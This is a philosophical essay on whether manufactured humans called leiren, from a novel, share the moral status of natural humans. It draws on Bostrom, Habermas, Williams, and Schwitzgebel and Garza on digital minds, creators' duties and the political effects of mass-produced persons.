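In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2011) propose a principle of ontogeny non-discrimination. Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in their ontogeny, or how they came to exist. A being has moral status if some ways of treating it are wrong for its own sake. A rock has no moral status, so crushing it does not wrong it.

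Attitudes to human reproduction support the principle. People once ranked one another by bloodline or caste, but few now defend the practice. In vitro fertilisation involves deliberate choice in making a child, yet the child counts for no less. Even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same standing as any other baby. Origin can still matter indirectly. A child left without a brain by a procedure during pregnancy would have a different status, but so would a child who lacked a brain from natural causes.

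Applied to leiren, the argument has three premises:

1. Leiren function as natural humans do.
2. Leiren have the same conscious experience as natural humans.
3. Leiren differ from natural humans only in how they came to exist.

If all three hold, destroying a leiren at the end of a fixed term is as wrong as killing a natural human.

The first premise has to concern the abilities that bear on moral status, since no two natural humans function exactly alike. Bostrom and Yudkowsky group these abilities under sentience, the capacity to feel, and sapience, which includes self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons. A strict reader could object that leiren have no fingerprints and may be unable to have children, but humans can lack either trait without losing sentience or sapience, as with a bricklayer who has worn his fingertips smooth or a woman past menopause.

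The second premise depends more on what Wang stipulates. An owner could claim that leiren wince and grieve without feeling anything. People normally assume that others are conscious because they have similar behaviour and similar brains, and an artificial mind might share only the behaviour. Leiren have both if the factory reproduces the human brain, so an owner who still doubted their feelings would have to doubt other people's too. The doubt would be more reasonable if leiren were human only on the outside, but the novel seems to rule that out by giving them human minds.

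The factory starts with non-living matter, but a finished leiren body need not contain anything unusual. Natural humans also build their bodies out of water, salt and dead food. This answers a possible objection to the third premise, that leiren also differ from natural humans in what they are made of. If leiren did turn out to contain strange materials, then under a companion principle those materials would matter only where they changed function or experience.

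In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza put the burden of proof on anyone, such as an owner, who rejects the principle. They argue that whoever gives one being less moral consideration than another must point to a relevant difference between them, and that only psychological and social differences are directly relevant. They imagine a society in which some members were constructed from raw materials as infants and nobody has noticed. Demoting those people on discovering their origin, they write, would be "a cruel moral mistake".

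Leiren have no parents, spouses or children, so they lack the family ties that connect natural humans. If social differences count, an owner could cite this one to justify owning them. But the law itself bars leiren from marrying and having children, and a society cannot cut people off from family life and then use their isolation as a reason to own them. Lacking family also does not reduce a person's standing, since an orphan with no living relatives keeps full standing.

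### The grown and the made

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas seems at first to offer the owner more help. *The Future of Human Nature* (Habermas, 2003) contrasts the grown with the made. A farmer or doctor works with a living process that has its own dynamics, while an engineer imposes a plan on passive material. Habermas fears that "liberal eugenics", a market in which parents would choose genetic traits for their children, would bring the engineer's attitude into the making of persons.

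He argues that an adolescent can dispute her parents' reasons for raising her as they did and break with their expectations, but she cannot reject a genome they chose for her in the same way, so she may find it hard to see herself as the sole author of her life. Her relation to the person who designed her is also permanently unequal, because she can never design him in turn. Until now, he observes, society has consisted of "persons born, not persons made", who could regard one another as equals by birth. He exempts treatment that prevents severe disease, since a doctor may presume that the patient will later agree to it.

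Habermas's argument against designing children requires that made persons be full members of the moral community, though an owner might infer the opposite from it. He objects to designing a child because she will be a person, entitled to lead her own life and to deal with others as an equal. If being made lowered her status, the designer would have taken nothing from her that she had a right to. Habermas also relies on Kant's rule that nobody may treat humanity simply as a means, and he says the community under that rule excludes no person. His distinction between born and made therefore gives the made person a legitimate complaint against her maker.

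Even his account leaves uncertain how heavy her burden would be. He asks why people should not get used to knowing about the design and shrug it off, and he thinks this knowledge is unlikely to displace the ordinary experience of living in one's own body.

Leiren differ from the designed child because most of their troubles begin after manufacture and come from being owned. Deng and Xie mention no talents or temperament that the makers choose for leiren, so it is unclear whether anyone designed their bodies around a life plan. Habermas treats social dependence as something that people can undo, unlike a genetic programme. A parliament could end the ownership of leiren, although no law could give them a say in their own manufacture.

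### Loyalty to one's own kind

A natural human could concede all of this and still say that a leiren is not one of us. In *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2006) defends that kind of loyalty. He thinks that humans matter more to humans, and he sees nothing wrong with that. He does not claim that they matter more from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, their being human is already a reason to send help, and we do not first ask how rational they are.

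Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replies that the two work differently. When racists have to justify themselves, they make false claims about intelligence or character, because skin colour alone does not look like a reason. Williams adds that other animals cannot ask for a justification, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about women or people of colour is already prejudiced.

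Whether leiren are human depends on the definition. Williams takes "human being" to mean an animal of a particular species. Leiren have no ancestors, so they fall outside the species if ancestry defines it, but they may well fall inside it if bodily make-up does. Either way, the contrast he draws between people and animals favours leiren, because they can understand the rules they live under, ask for the reasons and find them poor. Years of submission may keep them quiet, but he remarks that oppressed groups come of age when they speak for themselves, and leiren could do that. An owner who asks only how "we" should treat "them" is in the same position as the prejudiced white man.

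Membership in humankind would also protect leiren whose abilities fail. Tests of sentience and sapience, like those of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, leave the moral status of infants and people with severe dementia open to dispute. Loyalty to fellow humans protects both groups without testing their abilities and, if leiren count as human, protects a senile leiren too.

If leiren are instead a separate kind, their case can be compared with one that Williams describes. He imagines benevolent aliens who know how to run a peaceful society and would painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their culture. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to a real ethical idea, though he acknowledges that lies and violence often go with group loyalty. He ends by asking the reader, "Which side are you on?" Natural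 humans who fear leiren might take this as encouragement, even though the aliens come uninvited and have the power to absorb their hosts, while humans manufactured leiren, who have no power at all.

Loyalty to one's community may justify helping its members first, but it does not justify owning leiren. A father may carry his own daughter out of a fire before he goes back for a stranger's, but that does not make the stranger's daughter his property. Loyalty to one's community also may not exclude leiren. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that artificial minds who work as advisers, assistants or factory hands may have closer ties to us than people on the other side of the globe. The natural humans in the novel who have grown fond of leiren already have such ties.

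### Competition and numbers

Those sympathisers still hesitate over equality because they fear competition. An example shows how serious the political competition could be. Suppose a country has 10 million natural humans, no births or deaths, and a factory that makes 500,000 leiren a year. After *t* years it has 500,000 × *t* leiren, who make up *t* / (20 + *t*) of the population.

| Years of manufacture | Number of leiren | Share of the vote if everyone has one |
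|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 million | 20% |
| 10 | 5 million | 33% |
| 20 | 10 million | 50% |
| 40 | 20 million | 67% |

Leiren equal natural humans in number after 20 years and outnumber them from then on. If leiren voted together, they could rewrite tax and property law, and natural humans could worry about that without being prejudiced.

Shulman and Bostrom consider the same problem for digital minds, which could copy themselves far faster than any factory could build leiren. Equal votes would soon give such minds political control, and equal claims to a basic income could exhaust the public budget. To decide which restrictions would be fair, they ask what we would accept if humans had the same powers. If people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit births, either by making would-be parents post a bond to cover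 the child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota.

The leiren factory is much like that reactor, since it turns lifeless material into people. A bond would make manufacturers pay in advance for each leiren's start in life. A quota would directly change the figures in the table. At 250,000 leiren a year, parity would take 40 years. If the factory kept making 500,000 a year but closed after ten years, leiren would remain a third of the electorate.

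Another of their remedies suits leiren badly. If people could copy themselves to win elections, the law might require each person to share one vote with their copies. That seems fair for exact copies, whose opinions start out the same as the original's. But leiren are not copies of the manufacturer, and dividing one vote among 500,000 of them would leave each with practically no vote.

Owning leiren, by contrast, does nothing to reduce their number, and the profit from selling them gives the factory a reason to make more. The power to destroy them does limit their number, but using it does terrible harm. Suppose every owner destroyed his leiren after ten years. The population would level off at 5 million, with owners killing 500,000 leiren every year. Closing the factory after ten years would also result in a population of 5 million without killing anyone, so a person who cared only about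 the balance of numbers would have no reason to prefer the killing.

The case is harder if the factory has already run for 30 years. There would then be 15 million leiren, and giving them the vote would immediately make them 60 per cent of the electorate, even if the factory closed. Leiren have ordinary human minds, so they would not necessarily vote as a bloc, though anger about their treatment could well unite them at first. A constitution could protect the basic rights of natural humans against any majority. It could also phase in the leiren vote over several elections, though whether that delay would be fair is debatable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that keeping some property rights and privileges for humans might be defensible as a practical compromise in a world of digital minds. Natural humans could have safeguards of this kind without owning leiren.

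Competition for work is an even weaker reason to let people own leiren. Mass-produced digital minds might push wages below what a human needs to live on, partly because they would cost so little to run. But leiren have human bodies and presumably need human food and housing, so free leiren would have to ask for a living wage like everyone else. Leiren who are property cannot ask for one, and an employer who can buy a worker has less reason to hire a natural human. Ownership could therefore make competition for ordinary jobs worse, and it would protect natural humans mainly in the posts that leiren were not allowed to hold.

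Bostrom makes the general point in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*. He says that the interests of existing people should guide the creation of new beings, and that we ought not to create beings that we expect will harm those interests. But once a possible being becomes actual, it joins the moral community and its own interests count. He adds that this protection covers people who do not exist yet, so it can be wrong to start a process now that will hurt them later. A factory that makes leiren for owners who may later destroy them is such a process.

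### What makers owe

An owner may argue that the leiren should be grateful, because they would never have lived if nobody had wanted to own one. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt. They imagine a robot with a human-like mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, he tells it to be thankful for the time it has had.

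They compare him to a couple, Ana and Vijay, who decide when their son turns nine that they would rather buy a boat than keep supporting him. The couple can't easily find anyone else to take the boy, so they kill him painlessly. They point out that he had eight happy years, and that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to pay until he was eighteen. Nobody would accept this excuse, yet the rule on leiren uses the same reasoning. It treats an owner's willingness to keep someone alive for a time as permission to end that life later.

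Schwitzgebel and Garza also argue that anyone who deliberately creates a being with a human-like mind owes it more than we ordinarily owe strangers. The creator becomes responsible for its welfare, and must either support it or send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the relationship to that of a parent and child or a god and its creature, and think that an employer's duties would usually be too weak.

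This is compatible with the ontogeny principle, because equal status does not mean that everyone owes a being the same things. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain that parents have duties to their own child that they would not have to another child who was exactly alike. So being made can change what a person is owed by giving particular people extra duties to that person.

It is not obvious who owes a maker's duties to a leiren, since a company runs the production line and a customer takes the product home. Schwitzgebel and Garza extend these duties to people who buy and launch an artificial being or adopt one from a previous caretaker. Buying a leiren would then be something like adopting a child, and the buyer would have obligations to it. They also hold that people who knowingly accept policies that harm their society's artificial beings share responsibility for the harm. That would include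 natural humans who own no leiren but vote to keep the system.

The parental model fits imperfectly if leiren leave the factory as adults, because a being with mature judgement does not need raising. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, also compare the duties of creators to those of a pet owner. That comparison may suit simpler artificial creatures, but it suits leiren badly. A kind owner may keep a dog for life and make all its important decisions, but a leiren with a human mind could reasonably object to both.

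Makers might hope to avoid the problem by building leiren who want to serve. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, are especially worried about artificial beings designed to want to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. Shulman and Bostrom are more open to shaping the preferences of new digital minds, partly because a programmer has to choose some preferences and may have no natural default. The makers of leiren do have a default, the ordinary human mind, and would have to justify departing from it to produce willing servants.

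### AI and legal personhood

Wang stipulates that leiren have human minds, but people dispute whether any current AI system has a mind that matters morally. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, warns that treating such systems as persons could sacrifice real human interests for nothing, while refusing could seriously wrong them. A reader's comment on the essay *The Stakes of AI Moral Status* argues that anyone who wants to protect beings with moral status will eventually have to address legal personhood, the standing to hold rights and duties in law, and notes that Idaho and Utah already rule it out for AI. An opponent of personhood could reply that granting it to AI systems would obscure the responsibility of the people who build and use them. The ontogeny principle cannot settle the dispute over AI, because it applies only to beings whose functioning and experience are already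 known to match.
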